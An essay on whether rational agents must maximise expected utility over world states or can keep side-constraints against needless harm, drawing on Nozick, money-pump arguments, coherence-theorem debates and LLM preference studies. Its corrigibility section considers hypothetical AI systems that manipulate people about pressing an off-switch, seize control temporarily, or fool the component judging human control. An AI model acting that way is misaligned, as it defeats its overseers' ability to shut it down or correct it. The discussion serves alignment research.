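# Must a rational agent maximise a utility function over outcomes, or can it hold constraints against needless harm?

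## Utility functions, outcomes and side-constraints

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose when it cannot be sure what its choices will bring about. An agent is anything that chooses among options, such as a person, a firm, a government or a computer program. The standard rule is that a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. One school of thought concludes from this rule that whatever a rational agent cares about must appear in its utility function, and that anything missing from the function will make no difference to what the agent does.

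Much of ordinary morality instead involves limits on what one may do in pursuit of any end, even a good one. Many people think that a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with the organs, and they do not reach that view by adding up deaths. Philosophers call moral theories with such limits deontological. Consequentialism is the rival view that only the states of affairs an act brings about can make it right or wrong. In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar adds a practical reason to care whether the limits fit with decision theory. Engineers already build artificial agents on decision theory, and he warns that those agents will all be consequentialists if nobody develops a deontological version.

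### Preferences, lotteries and expected utility

An agent prefers X to Y if it ranks X above Y and would take X when those were the only two on offer. Few interesting choices have certain results, so decision theorists work with lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each, and a sure thing is just a lottery with one entry. A utility function assigns one real number to each outcome, such that the agent prefers the option with the higher expected number. To find the expected number, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

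EU(option) = p₁ × u(o₁) + p₂ × u(o₂) + …

Lazar's example is a firefighter deciding whether to start a hazard-reduction burn, a deliberate fire meant to lower the danger from later ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a successful burn is worth 10, an escaped burn −200, and no burn 0. If there is a 2% chance that the wind turns and the burn escapes, the expected utility of burning is 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 200 = 5.8, so she should light it. If the chance is 10%, the expected utility is −11, so she should not.

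Lazar treats utility as a measure of how strongly an agent's reasons, whatever they are, support an outcome. "Utility" here does not mean pleasure, welfare or money, so someone who cared only about cathedrals would also have a utility function.

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries fit this formula if and only if they satisfy four conditions, called axioms.

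- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
- Independence: an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a gamble with some chance of X and otherwise Z to a gamble with the same chance of Y and otherwise Z.
- Continuity: if an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good, by its own lights, as getting Y for sure.

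The agent need not do any arithmetic. The numbers summarise its preferences, and changing their zero point or unit would not alter anything it does. The axioms also do not restrict what an agent may want, and Lazar points out that a moral monster could satisfy them all. The theorem does not settle whether a rational agent must satisfy the axioms. The best-known arguments for this requirement involve money pumps, which are series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that leave it worse off than when it began.

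Lazar, a deontologist, argues that deontological choice under risk will quite likely violate the transitivity axiom. The argument uses a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A person may go golfing rather than save a drowning child at high personal risk, and may save the child at that risk rather than keep an appointment, but may not go golfing rather than keep the appointment. So "it is permissible to do X rather than Y" is not a transitive relation. Lazar's inference seems a little hasty, because the axiom is about what an agent prefers, not what it may do. Someone who prefers saving the child to keeping the appointment, and keeping the appointment to golfing, has a transitive ranking and does nothing forbidden. Kamm's case leads to intransitive preferences only if an agent makes use of every permission it has.

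### The builder's three routes

Consider a builder who must run a road through a town and can choose among three routes.

| Route | Value of the project | Homes destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 |
| B | 96 | 5 |
| C | 92 | 0 |

The builder knows these figures for certain, and the owners have not agreed to lose their homes. A builder whose utility function counts only project value takes route A because it is worth four points more than route B, not out of ill will toward the homeowners. The difference would still be four points if route A destroyed a thousand homes.

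Whether the builder's utility function can take the homes into account depends on what it assigns numbers to. Whatever a utility function is defined over is called an outcome, which can be either a world state or a history. A world state is a complete description of how things are at one time, without how they came about. A history is a complete sequence of states and actions, including who did what and when.

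The finished road along route B has five empty plots beside it. In one history, the builder demolished the five houses that stood there. In another, a flood carried them off the winter before, and the builder found the ground already clear. The two histories would normally leave different traces, such as court records and angry neighbours. If every such trace has gone and the town is now identical in both cases, the world state is the same, and a utility function over world states must give both cases the same number. An agent with such a function can care that five homes are missing, but it can care that it destroyed them only in so far as that fact has left a trace in the present.

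A utility function over histories avoids this difficulty, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem allows one. In Lazar's summary of orthodox decision theory, outcomes are full descriptions of the world, including its past and the fact that the agent performed the act. Restricting the utility function to world states is an extra assumption about what rational agents care about.

### Rights as goals and rights as side-constraints

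The classic account of limits on action comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick. His *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) defends a minimal state, which does little more than protect people's rights. He understood rights as "moral side constraints upon what we may do", a phrase quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Theory of Rights* (2022).

Nozick contrasted side-constraints with what he called a utilitarianism of rights, the view that we should minimise violations of rights, giving more weight to serious ones. LibreTexts' *Anarchy, State, and Utopia (Robert Nozick)* gives his example of a mob that is about to violate many people's rights, and an official who could calm it by knowingly punishing an innocent man. If the goal is to minimise violations, the official should punish him, because the total will be lower. But if rights are side-constraints, the official may not punish him,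 even to protect other people from the mob.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* gives a more schematic case in which the two views differ. W is about to kill X, Y and Z, and A can stop him only by killing B, who is innocent. On Nozick's view, A must not kill B. A then complies with the constraint, even though W violates it three times and three people die instead of one.

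A consequentialist can add respect for rights to her list of good things, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* explains that this does not make her a deontologist. She still thinks an act is right only in so far as it produces the most of what is on the list. A deontologist thinks each agent must obey the norm, but no one is required to maximise overall obedience to it. Philosophers describe this difference in terms of agent-neutral and agent-relative reasons. An agent-neutral reason is a reason for everyone, while an agent-relative reason, such as a parent's reason to look after her own child, belongs to a particular agent and need not be a reason for anyone else.

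Portmore (2021), in *Consequentializing Constraints*, defines a moral view as containing a constraint against acts of some type if it prohibits an agent from performing such an act even to prevent two or more others from each performing a morally comparable one. Without the words "morally comparable", classical utilitarianism would count as containing a constraint against failing to maximise utility. It forbids an agent to fall short of the maximum even to stop two others from falling short, but only because the agent's shortfall would then have to be larger than both of theirs combined.

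Portmore then distinguishes two ways of having a constraint. One is to give the agent an additional end, such as never breaking a promise, and weigh it heavily against the others. The other is Nozick's side-constraint, which forbids the agent to perform the act for the sake of any end, even that of reducing the number of its own violations. If a builder foresees that it will give in to pressure and demolish three homes next year unless it demolishes one now, a side-constraint still forbids demolishing the one. Portmore argues for the version with weighted ends, so he has no stake in making side-constraints look sensible, and he describes them fairly.

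If the builder has a side-constraint against destroying people's homes without their consent, it rules out routes A and B and takes the most valuable remaining route, C, with a value of 92. A builder whose constraint covers only needless harm also takes route C, provided that harm counts as needless when avoiding it means giving up only eight points in a hundred.

A third builder has no constraint, but subtracts one point from the project's value for every home that anyone destroys. It scores routes A, B and C at 90, 91 and 92, so it also builds along route C, and observing that one choice does not show which kind of builder made it. The builders choose differently if a second developer will flatten twenty homes across town unless the builder takes route B. The builder that subtracts points now gets 96 − 5 = 91 from route B and 92 − 20 = 72 from route C, so it demolishes five homes to save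 twenty. Both constrained builders stay on route C, because they can spare the five homes by giving up four points of their own project's value, and the other developer's actions do not lift the limit on what they may do themselves.

Nozick defended side-constraints by appealing to the separateness of persons. An individual may sensibly accept pain at the dentist now to have less pain later, because the same person bears the pain and gets the benefit. But there is no larger social being that suffers when one person loses a home and gains when others get a better road. There are only individual people, and using one of them to benefit the others gives that person nothing in return. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Nozick finds a gap in this argument. If benefits to one person do not cancel out harms to another, that might show that nobody is required to make the sacrifice,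 but it is a further claim that others wrong a person by imposing it. The entry judges Nozick's case for that further claim suggestive but not compelling.

A side-constraint can allow for exceptions. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2011) notes that some deontologists think constraints are absolute, as Roman Catholic moral theology has traditionally held of intentionally killing the innocent, while others would let an agent override them to avoid a catastrophe. Portmore observes that much depends on how specifically the forbidden act is described. A ban on all killing is untenable because it rules out killing in self-defence. A ban on killing an innocent, unthreatening person against their will, unless doing so produces at least 1,000 units of good, is far more plausible, and it can be absolute because the exception is part of the act's description. The constraint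 against needless harm works in the same way. It lets the builder destroy homes, except those that could be spared with little or no loss to the road, and this narrower ban can be as strict as one likes.

The builder in the example has neither the owners' consent nor any plan to pay them, and either would complicate the case. An owner who sells willingly has waived the right, so no constraint applies. Nozick argued that some crossings of a person's rights are allowable if the victim receives full compensation, though he also wrote that such a system uses people as means.

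### Two theses and three questions

The dispute is between two claims.

The exhaustiveness thesis is the claim that any sufficiently rational agent acts to maximise the expected value of a utility function over world states, and that every consideration that affects its choices does so through that function.

The constraint thesis: an agent can stably hold side-constraints, including one against needless harm, without being irrational.

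"Stably" means that the agent still has the constraint after reflecting on it, being offered clever trades, and having the chance to rewrite its own motives.

The two claims conflict less if "world states" is replaced with "histories", because a utility function over histories can give a very low number to any history in which the agent itself does needless harm. But refuting the exhaustiveness thesis would not establish the constraint thesis. Even if rational agents turn out not to need a utility function, constraints might still prove too fragile to keep.

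Arguments about these claims tend to run together three questions that have separate answers.

Philosophers use the term "consequentialising" for trying to rewrite a moral rule as the maximisation of some ranking of outcomes, which would let a utility function describe what a constrained agent does. Lazar thinks this can probably produce a ranking for any moral theory, and that agent-relative reasons are enough to capture constraints. But he denies that a maximising rule can capture every plausible theory once risk is involved, mainly because morality often leaves people free to do less than the best. Even if a utility function described everything an agent did, that would not show that the agent aimed to maximise it. Physicists can describe a ray of light as taking the quickest path between two points without implying that light has a goal.

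Whether it is irrational to hold a constraint depends on what an agent has reason to do. Fitting a utility function to the builder's behaviour does not show that the behaviour makes sense, and behaviour that fits no utility function is at fault only if the axioms are requirements of reason.

Whether constrained agents would survive is a question of cause and effect, and much of the evidence comes from biology and economics. The builder on route C earns 92 where a less scrupulous rival earns 100. Whether that difference drives it out of business depends on factors such as how the town awards contracts and how people treat a firm that has demolished their neighbours' homes. An honest shopkeeper can be ruined by thieves without having reasoned badly, and the same would be true of the builder if it went bankrupt.

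## The argument that a rational agent must maximise expected utility

The usual case for the exhaustiveness thesis is that agents who do not maximise expected utility end up losing things they want, and that a clever enough agent would not let this happen to it. With the conclusion about constraints added, the argument goes like this:

1. An agent whose choices fit no expected-utility function is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
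2. Sufficiently advanced agents do not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So the choices of sufficiently advanced agents fit an expected-utility function.
4. That function assigns its numbers to world states.
5. So sufficiently advanced agents have no side-constraints.

One strategy dominates another if it does better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. For example, keeping something for free dominates paying for it. Philosophers call lines 1 to 3 a coherence argument. Line 5 follows from lines 3 and 4, because a function over world states depends on who did what only through the traces their actions leave.

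The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro seems to have been the first to argue this way about AI, according to *There are no coherence theorems*, a 2023 forum post by the philosopher Elliott Thornley (EJT). In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), Omohundro offered a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem "derived from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms". A year later, in *The Basic AI Drives*, he wrote that a system can always represent its preferences by expected utility unless it has vulnerabilities that make it lose resources for no benefit. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the idea in his essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. According to him, a large family of "coherence theorems" all imply that if you are not undermining your own goals, other people can view you as maximising expected utility.

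### What the theorems prove

EJT looked up the theorems that people cite and found that none of them delivers line 1.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that an agent maximises expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy the four axioms of completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. It does not imply that an agent that breaks an axiom will lose out in trades, be exploited or come to any other harm. The same is true of the statistician Leonard Savage's theorem, which also starts from axioms. Savage derived the agent's probabilities from its preferences, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern took them as given.

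The complete class theorem comes closer, because it is about dominated strategies. Under the theorem, a policy (a plan for what to do after each observation the agent might make) escapes domination if and only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities that gives every possible circumstance a chance above zero. But this holds only for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. EJT explains where the proof fails for an agent that cannot rank some pair of results. Without a complete ranking, there is no single number for each result, so the policy does not correspond to a point in space. The proof derives the probabilities from a plane separating that point from the policies that would dominate it, and without the point there is no such plane.

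Several readers of the post thought this was a quarrel about words. One objected that theorems about coherent agents obviously exist, and that by EJT's reasoning there would be no impossibility theorems about voting either, since their assumptions sometimes fail too. EJT replied that people may use the label however they like if they do not claim that any of these theorems establishes line 1. He seems right, and his critics mostly did not dispute the mathematics. They also complained that nobody believes a powerful agent must be a perfect maximiser, since it could have some quirk that never comes up, but he was disputing the weaker claim that every non-maximiser would pursue a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation.

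The important dispute is whether the axioms, and completeness in particular, can be justified in some other way. Omohundro left out completeness, and so treated a ranking without cycles as if it covered everything. Money pumps are the obvious place to look for a better argument.

### How a money pump works

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) sets out to defend each axiom with a money-pump argument. He opens with a version of an example from 1955. A university has offered a new professor contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank costs her only $500. But she prefers C to A, because $1,000 is too much to give up for a title.

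The dean tells her he could change her contract for a small payment. She pays him $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She now has the contract she started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean can offer her the same swaps again.

This would not work on a professor who knew the dean's plan. She would realise that if she swapped C for B, she would then pay to get A back and end up with A and $60 less. She prefers C to that, so she would pay once, stop at C, and have a contract she likes better than her first one. Working out what one would do at the end and reasoning back to the start is called backward induction, and it defeats the simple pump.

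The dean can get round this by asking for the money first. He offers to leave her alone with contract A for $20. If she refuses, he will offer her B for nothing, and if she refuses that, he will offer her C for nothing. If she refuses all three offers, she keeps A. She reasons that she would accept the last offer, since she prefers C to A. Refusing B would therefore leave her with C, so she would take B, which she prefers to C. Refusing the first offer would therefore leave her with B, and she would rather pay $20 for A. She knew the whole scheme in advance, yet she has paid for something she could have kept for free by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson shows that if her preferences survive small changes in money, a longer version of the scheme takes more than $1,000,000 from her.

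If she resolved to refuse every offer, she would have to turn down C at the end while preferring it to A, and Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to choose against what one prefers all things considered. She could also change her preferences, but she would then be conceding that something was wrong with them. This is a good argument against circular preferences, at least if she cares only about contracts and money.

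### Options that an agent does not rank

An agent can avoid cycles and still have no utility function. EJT imagines someone who is choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it, just as an extra dollar settles the choice between two pots of ten dollars. But they may well still have no preference after the dollar is added. A lack of preference that persists when either option is slightly improved is a preferential gap, and the completeness axiom forbids such gaps. Even if the person must choose, they can pick the egg without ranking it above the album or equal to it.

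Gaps in preference matter here because an agent that refuses to weigh something against other goods is likely to have them. A builder might have no preference between a road worth four points more and a road that spares five homes, and still have none when the first road is worth five points more. A side-constraint is not a gap of this kind, since a builder who has one firmly rejects the destructive route. But if reason does not require completeness, line 1 fails for everybody.

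The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for agents with preferential gaps. Suppose A is the egg, B is the album, and A− is the egg minus a dollar. The agent prefers A to A−, but has a gap between B and each of them. It starts with A, and a trader offers to swap it for B. The agent has no preference between the two, so it may accept. The trader then offers A− for B, and the agent may accept for the same reason. It now has the egg it started with and one dollar less.

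But this agent never had to make either trade. EJT proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one the agent has already turned down. Once the agent has given up A, it will not take A−, so it keeps the album. The policy stops every pump of this sort, because each one works only if the agent ends up with something worse than it could have had.

The policy would be a poor defence if it made the agent act against its own preferences, but EJT sketches a proof that it never does. Suppose that an agent can take X now, or turn X down and then choose between Y and Z. The policy makes the agent act against its preferences only if the agent prefers Y to Z but can't choose Y because Y is worse than X. By transitivity, Z is then worse than X too. An agent that foresaw this would take X at the start, because both later options are worse, and so would never face the choice between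 Y and Z. The same reasoning extends to longer series of choices.

The proof assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive, that it can use backward induction, and that it knows in advance which trades are coming. Without that knowledge it can lose, because it might pass up A in the hope of A plus a dollar and then be left with only A− and something even worse. EJT answers that an agent with complete preferences could make the same mistake, so the loss is due to the agent's beliefs rather than its incomplete preferences.

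A commenter found a flaw in the policy's original wording. Suppose an agent refuses to sell a promising lottery ticket for $10, the ticket loses, and somebody then offers $9 for the worthless slip. The policy would make the agent refuse, because $9 is worse than the $10 it turned down. EJT accepted this and restricted the policy to cases where the agent has not learned the result of any gamble in the meantime. The researcher John Wentworth had earlier suggested that agents with gaps should trade only for things they strictly prefer, which also blocks Chang's pump. But an agent following his rule would not swap the egg for the album even if it knew it could then swap the album for the egg plus a dollar.

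### Gustafsson's pump for completeness

Gustafsson agrees that Chang's pump only tempts the agent, and he designed another meant to force the agent. Here is his version with the egg and the album.

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Egg, less $1 | Offer 2 |
| 2 | Egg, less $2 | Offer 3 |
| 3 | Album | Offer 4 |
| 4 | Album, less $1 | Keeps the egg |

At offer 4 the agent has no preference, so it might accept or refuse. If it refuses offer 3, it risks ending up with the album less $1, which is worse than the album it could get by accepting, and it has no chance of anything it prefers to the album. Gustafsson concludes that it must accept offer 3. Offer 2 is then a choice between the egg less $2 and the album, and the agent might again choose either. So if it refuses offer 1, it risks getting the egg less $2, with no chance of anything it prefers to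 the egg less $1. It therefore accepts offer 1 and pays the dollar, although it could have kept the egg for free by refusing every offer.

An agent with EJT's policy runs no risk by refusing the album at offer 3, because having turned it down, it will not take the album less $1 at offer 4.

Gustafsson considers a similar policy, sticking to a plan unless one prefers to abandon it. He admits that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required this policy, but he does not think it does. On his view, whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still get. At offer 4 the undamaged album is no longer available, so the agent's earlier refusal of it is irrelevant, and taking the damaged album would not be irrational. He holds that the agent must guard against that possibility even if the agent is certain that it would keep the egg.

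That last step is hard to accept. The agent only needs to know that it won't abandon the plan, even if abandoning it would perhaps not be irrational, and sticking to the plan leaves it no worse off by its own standards. A commenter on EJT's post gave an example. If I have no preference between an apple and a banana, it would be strange to insist that I take the banana because the apple comes with a tiny chance that I will later swap it for a slightly worse banana. That would make sense if the two were exactly tied, because then any small risk would make the apple the worse choice. When there is a gap instead, a small risk isn't enough to create a preference.

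EJT also points out that Gustafsson's conclusion is about what reason requires, while people who argue about AI want to predict what advanced agents will do. To do so, they must assume that advanced agents will ignore options they previously turned down. There is little reason to expect this of an agent that can protect itself by remembering those options.

Other critics of EJT argued that an agent that remembers and sticks to its past choices will look from the outside as if it had complete preferences, and that decision theory is only about outward behaviour. EJT replied that the agent's choices fill in its preferences only gradually. After it has picked A over B, it must act as if it preferred A to a slightly worse B, but it can still choose either A or a slightly better B. Given a wide enough variety of past decisions, it would have to behave like an agent with complete preferences, but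 that could take a very long time or never happen.

### Without completeness

If gaps are allowed, the rest of Gustafsson's case loses much of its force, because he builds each argument on the ones before it.

His argument for transitivity assumes completeness. Without that assumption, an agent could prefer A to B and B to C but have a gap between A and C. A commenter on EJT's post tried to money-pump such an agent by letting it choose C over A, then charging it a penny to move up to B and another to move up to A. An agent with foresight just picks A at the start. But it would also pay a penny for A at the start to avoid paying two later, even though it might pick either A or C if no further trades were coming. EJT found this behaviour weird and was inclined to call it irrational, though the agent never ends up with something worse than it could have had. He also became less sure that advanced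 AI systems would know their trades in advance, and accepted that there might be reason to expect them to have transitive preferences after all.

The case for independence is somewhat stronger. Suppose a woman prefers a trip to Rome to a trip to Paris, but prefers a coin toss between Paris and nothing to a coin toss between Rome and nothing. She holds a ticket that wins the Paris trip if the coin lands heads, and a dealer offers to go away for $1. If she refuses and the coin lands heads, he will offer to swap Paris for Rome. She knows she would accept, so refusing to pay would in effect give her the coin toss for Rome, which she likes less. She therefore pays the dollar, although she could have kept the Paris ticket for free by refusing both offers.

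Gustafsson notes that this pump does not need completeness, so EJT goes slightly too far when he writes that all of Gustafsson's pumps for the other axioms depend on it. But the pump shows only that a rational agent does not reverse its preference between two options when both are mixed with the same chance of a third. Expected utility theory requires the agent to keep its preference, rather than become indifferent or have a preferential gap. Gustafsson's argument for this stronger condition does use completeness, along with transitivity.

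Gustafsson considers his case for continuity the weakest of the four. His example is someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and either to sudden death, but will not accept any chance of death, however small, for a second candy bar. He shows that such a person would pay a fixed sum to remove an arbitrarily small risk. He calls this almost a money pump, because whoever takes the money has to give something in return. The axiom matters to any rule that puts one consideration ahead of all others.

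So if agents may have gaps in their preferences, money pumps still count against circular preferences and against reversals like the one with the tickets, but avoiding these requires much less than maximising expected utility.

### Attempts to prove a better theorem

In May 2023 another forum post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, took up EJT's challenge. It considered games in which a player makes a series of moves without knowing some fact about the world, and asked whether every strategy that does not maximise expected utility is dominated by another. It allowed that the player might not be able to rank every pair of outcomes, but assumed transitivity.

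A strategy can fail to maximise expected utility even if no other strategy dominates it. In one simple game, the player can either refuse to play and get nothing, or name any whole number. The player loses if that number matches a hidden one, and wins otherwise. No strategy dominates refusing, because any number the player names might be the hidden one. But no expected-utility maximiser would refuse. If losing is worth −1,000,000 and winning is worth 1, playing is better than refusing as long as the player names a number with less than about a one-in-a-million chance of being the hidden one. Such a number must exist, because there are infinitely many numbers and their chances add up to 1. The same reasoning works however bad it is to lose and however little there is to win.

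A reader objected that the player who refuses must be wrong to pass up free money. The player may be wrong, but the objection assumes that a rational agent must be guided by odds, which is what the theorem was supposed to prove. The author says the conjecture holds for games with one move, by the complete class theorem. This presumably requires a limited number of options, since the player in the counterexample could name the number in a single move. The author did not know whether the conjecture holds for games with many moves but a fixed maximum length.

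Commenters on EJT's post suggested a weaker result that looks more promising, in which an agent with preference gaps is described by a set of utility functions instead of one. The agent prefers A to B when every function in the set ranks A higher, and has a gap when the rankings differ. EJT thought this roughly matched an existing theorem. Such an agent is more like a committee than a maximiser, and it takes a trade only if no member would lose and at least one would gain. Human preferences may also work this way.

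### Do more capable agents become more coherent?

Line 2 has some appeal as a prediction, because advanced agents might tend to maximise expected utility even if no theorem shows that they must. An agent that notices it is spending resources on things it could have had for free has a reason to stop, and rivals may exploit an agent that continues.

But avoiding losses is only one pressure on an agent. One commenter on EJT's post pointed out that scoring every option consistently takes a lot of work, and that a clever agent might decide not to bother. An AI system might also learn incomplete preferences from the humans it imitates, or its designers might train it to do nothing in unfamiliar situations, whatever trade it is offered. Gustafsson answers the worry about effort by pointing to a calculator, which does not store the sum of every pair of numbers but has a method for finding any sum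 on request. He thinks completeness requires only a method of this kind. Another commenter suggested that minds become more coherent on their own, because people tend to start liking what they have chosen.

Language models, which are AI systems that learn to produce text from a very large amount of human writing, provide some direct evidence. *Utility Engineering* (2025) examined the choices these models make across a wide range of scenarios. It tested whether each model's stated preferences fit one consistent utility function, to find out whether the models have coherent values or only repeat opinions. More capable models appear to have more coherent preferences. The paper concluded that developers may not be able to steer these systems just by correcting their outward behaviour, and should study and shape their underlying values.

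If the trend is real, it supports line 3 without theorems or money pumps, though how strongly is less clear. A model that states consistent preferences might still lose money over a series of trades, and a model with a few gaps might never lose any. Gaps are also easy to miss. A model that must pick between the egg and the album will seem either to prefer one or to choose at random, and to tell a gap from indifference, one has to add a dollar to one side and ask again. A utility function can fit a large set of answers well without fitting all of them, but completeness allows no exceptions. What a model says it prefers may also differ from what it does when carrying out a task. The study dates from February 2025, and developers have since released much more capable models, which may or may not continue the trend. The study is a reason to think that capable systems will be roughly like maximisers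 in many of their choices, but it is not much evidence that they will give up anything for a large enough gain in something else.

### The axioms do not mention world states

Even if all of these objections fail and every advanced agent satisfies all four axioms, line 4 would still need its own defence, because the axioms also allow a utility function over histories.

For example, a builder could score each history by the value of the project minus 1,000 for every home that the builder itself demolishes, and always choose the option with the highest expected score. This builder satisfies all the axioms, because any agent that ranks lotteries by the expected value of some function does. The finished road along route B is worth 96, so the history scores 96 if a flood cleared the five plots, but 96 − 5,000 = −4,904 if the builder cleared them. The town may be in the same state today in both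 cases, so no function over world states could give these two scores. Conversely, an agent that cared only about world states could have cyclic preferences among them, which would violate the axioms. So neither the axioms nor the restriction to world states implies the other. The example doesn't settle whether the builder has a real side-constraint or just a very strong dislike of demolishing homes.

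EJT approaches the same issue differently, by describing an agent that pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. The agent is wasting its money if it cares about flavours, and will presumably stop, but it may be getting what it wants if it cares about sequences of trades. An observer cannot predict what the agent will do without knowing which of these it cares about, and that cannot be deduced from any axiom.

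Gustafsson sees that his own project would be in danger if an agent could treat "the egg less a dollar, when I could have had the egg" as a special outcome and dislike it as much as it pleased, because then no pattern of choices would count as a mistake. So he counts two outcomes as different only if a rational agent could fail to be indifferent between them, and he argues that it is irrational to care for its own sake about keeping to a plan or about being the victim of a money pump. He acknowledges that this is a substantial claim about what people may rationally want, and that a purely formal decision theory has no such restriction.

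But Gustafsson lets outcomes include more than the resulting world state. He discusses a mother who has one treat for two children, Abigail and Benjamin, and would rather toss a coin than hand it to either of them. If Abigail wins the toss, she has the treat, as she would if her mother had given it to her directly. Gustafsson holds that if the mother's preference is rational, these are different outcomes, because in one of them Abigail got the treat fairly. So one of the most thorough defenders of the axioms allows that a rational agent may care how a result came about.

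Anyone who keeps line 4 therefore has to explain why an agent may care about a fair coin toss but not about whether it demolished the houses itself, and no money pump explains this.

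## Whether a constraint can be rewritten as part of the outcome

The empty plots beside route B, which look the same whether the builder or a flood cleared them, illustrate a short general proof. Take two histories, h₁ and h₂, that end in the same world state s. In h₁ the agent harms someone, and every trace of the harm later disappears. In h₂ the agent harms nobody. A utility function over final world states has only s to put a number on, so

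u(h₁) = u(s) = u(h₂)

and the agent is indifferent between the two histories. An agent that obeyed a ban on the harm would prefer h₂, so no function of this kind can express the ban. A more complicated function would not help, because there is still only one s. And if the harmful history ended in the same state except for one extra dollar in the agent's pocket, an agent that valued money would do the harm.

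A function over histories can give 0 to h₂ and −1,000 to h₁.

The proof covers any description of the world that is coarse enough for an agent to use. It does not cover a complete description of every particle if the laws of physics are reversible. Such a description would then fix everything that happened before, so two different histories would never end in exactly the same state, and a ranking of final states would also be a ranking of histories. Steven Byrnes, discussing this point with readers of his forum post about AI, *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, calls it "kinda an irrelevant technicality", which seems right. A preference for telling the truth right now would become an unfathomably complicated preference about where atoms are decades later.

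### Future states and other preferences

Byrnes says an agent has preferences over future states if it chooses by how the world will be after its course of action ends, usually long after. Other preferences can depend on anything, including what happens along the way. An example is someone's preference for holding their fork in their left hand.

Byrnes drew the distinction while thinking about corrigibility, which here means that an AI system lets people switch it off or change its goals. He sketches a system that scores each plan on whether there will ultimately be lots of paperclips and whether humans will remain in control. Only the first criterion is about future states, because a plan to take control away from people now and give it back later would satisfy "humans will eventually wind up in control" but not "humans will remain in control".

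One commenter objected that states contain records. If a logbook lists every event as it happens, a preference about what the logbook will contain in fifty years can replace a preference about the events. Byrnes answered that if the agent can tamper with the logbook, it will, and the preference no longer protects anything, while if nobody can tamper with it, the agent in effect has a preference over histories and the logbook is only an implementation detail. Real records fall between these extremes, so a builder that cares only about how many demolitions appear in the town's register has a reason to demolish less, and also a reason to bribe the registrar.

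Another objection was that histories are consequences too, so an agent that cares about them is still a consequentialist. Byrnes treated this mostly as a question of terminology and reworded the post. But the same commenter also argued that even histories leave out something important. Suppose an AI system ranks histories in which someone presses the off-switch and the system shuts down above those in which someone presses it and the system keeps running. If it also ranks histories in which nobody presses the switch above both, or below both, it has a reason to manipulate people about pressing it. People want the system to shut down if they press the switch, and whether it would do so doesn't depend on whether anyone actually presses it. Byrnes replied that one could score whole histories on whether the system behaved corrigibly, with low marks for manipulation. The commenter accepted that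 this might work, but suspected it would run into trouble because the system's own reasoning is part of the history it has to score.

The commenter who had brought up the logbook also thought the planning part of such a system would learn to fool the part that judges whether humans are in control. Byrnes compared the system to a woman named Sally who wants to save the rainforest. She would refuse a machine that made her falsely believe she had saved it, because she judges the offer by what she cares about now. He conceded that her concept of saving the rainforest could still go wrong in strange cases, such as a plan to move every tree and animal to another planet.

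Some earlier formal work on shutting down AI systems had already assigned utility or reward to whole histories. The commenter who pointed this out suggested that using future states might be a simplification for thought experiments. So critics of the exhaustiveness thesis should be careful about whom they attribute it to.

### Turning a rule into a ranking

Philosophers reached the same issue by asking whether any moral rule could be rewritten as a ranking of outcomes. Dreier (1993), in *Structures of normative theories*, described a simple method, which Brown (2011) quotes in *Consequentialize This*. The method counts the features of an act that are relevant under a theory as part of the act's consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence. If the ban is absolute, broken promises get a negative weight that takes priority over all other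 considerations.

Counting a broken promise as part of a bad outcome is not quite enough to capture a constraint against breaking promises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives the case of Abe, who can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking one of his own. Most people think he should keep it. But two broken promises are worse than one, however bad each is, so under a ranking that everyone shares, Abe should break his. The usual solution is to let the ranking vary with the agent. Abe ranks the outcome in which he keeps his promise first because he has a special responsibility for his own promises, while a bystander has no reason to rank it first.

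The ranking also has to vary with time. Schroeder (2017), in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, describes an absolute constraint against lying as roughly the view that each agent should assign infinite disvalue to her own lies. Suppose she could avoid telling two lies next week by telling one today. Both options then have infinite disvalue, so the ranking gives her no reason to stay honest today. To reproduce the constraint, she needs a ranking today that treats lying today as worse than lying twice next week, and a new ranking next week that treats a lie told then as worse than two told later.

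A single fixed ranking could imitate this by weighing earlier lies far more heavily than later ones. But it would give odd results when she isn't about to lie. If she had to choose between two jobs, it would rank one that will lead her to lie ten times in 2030 above one that will lead her to lie once in 2029. So consequentialising tends to produce a family of rankings, one for each agent at each time, whereas the exhaustiveness thesis requires a single function for each agent.

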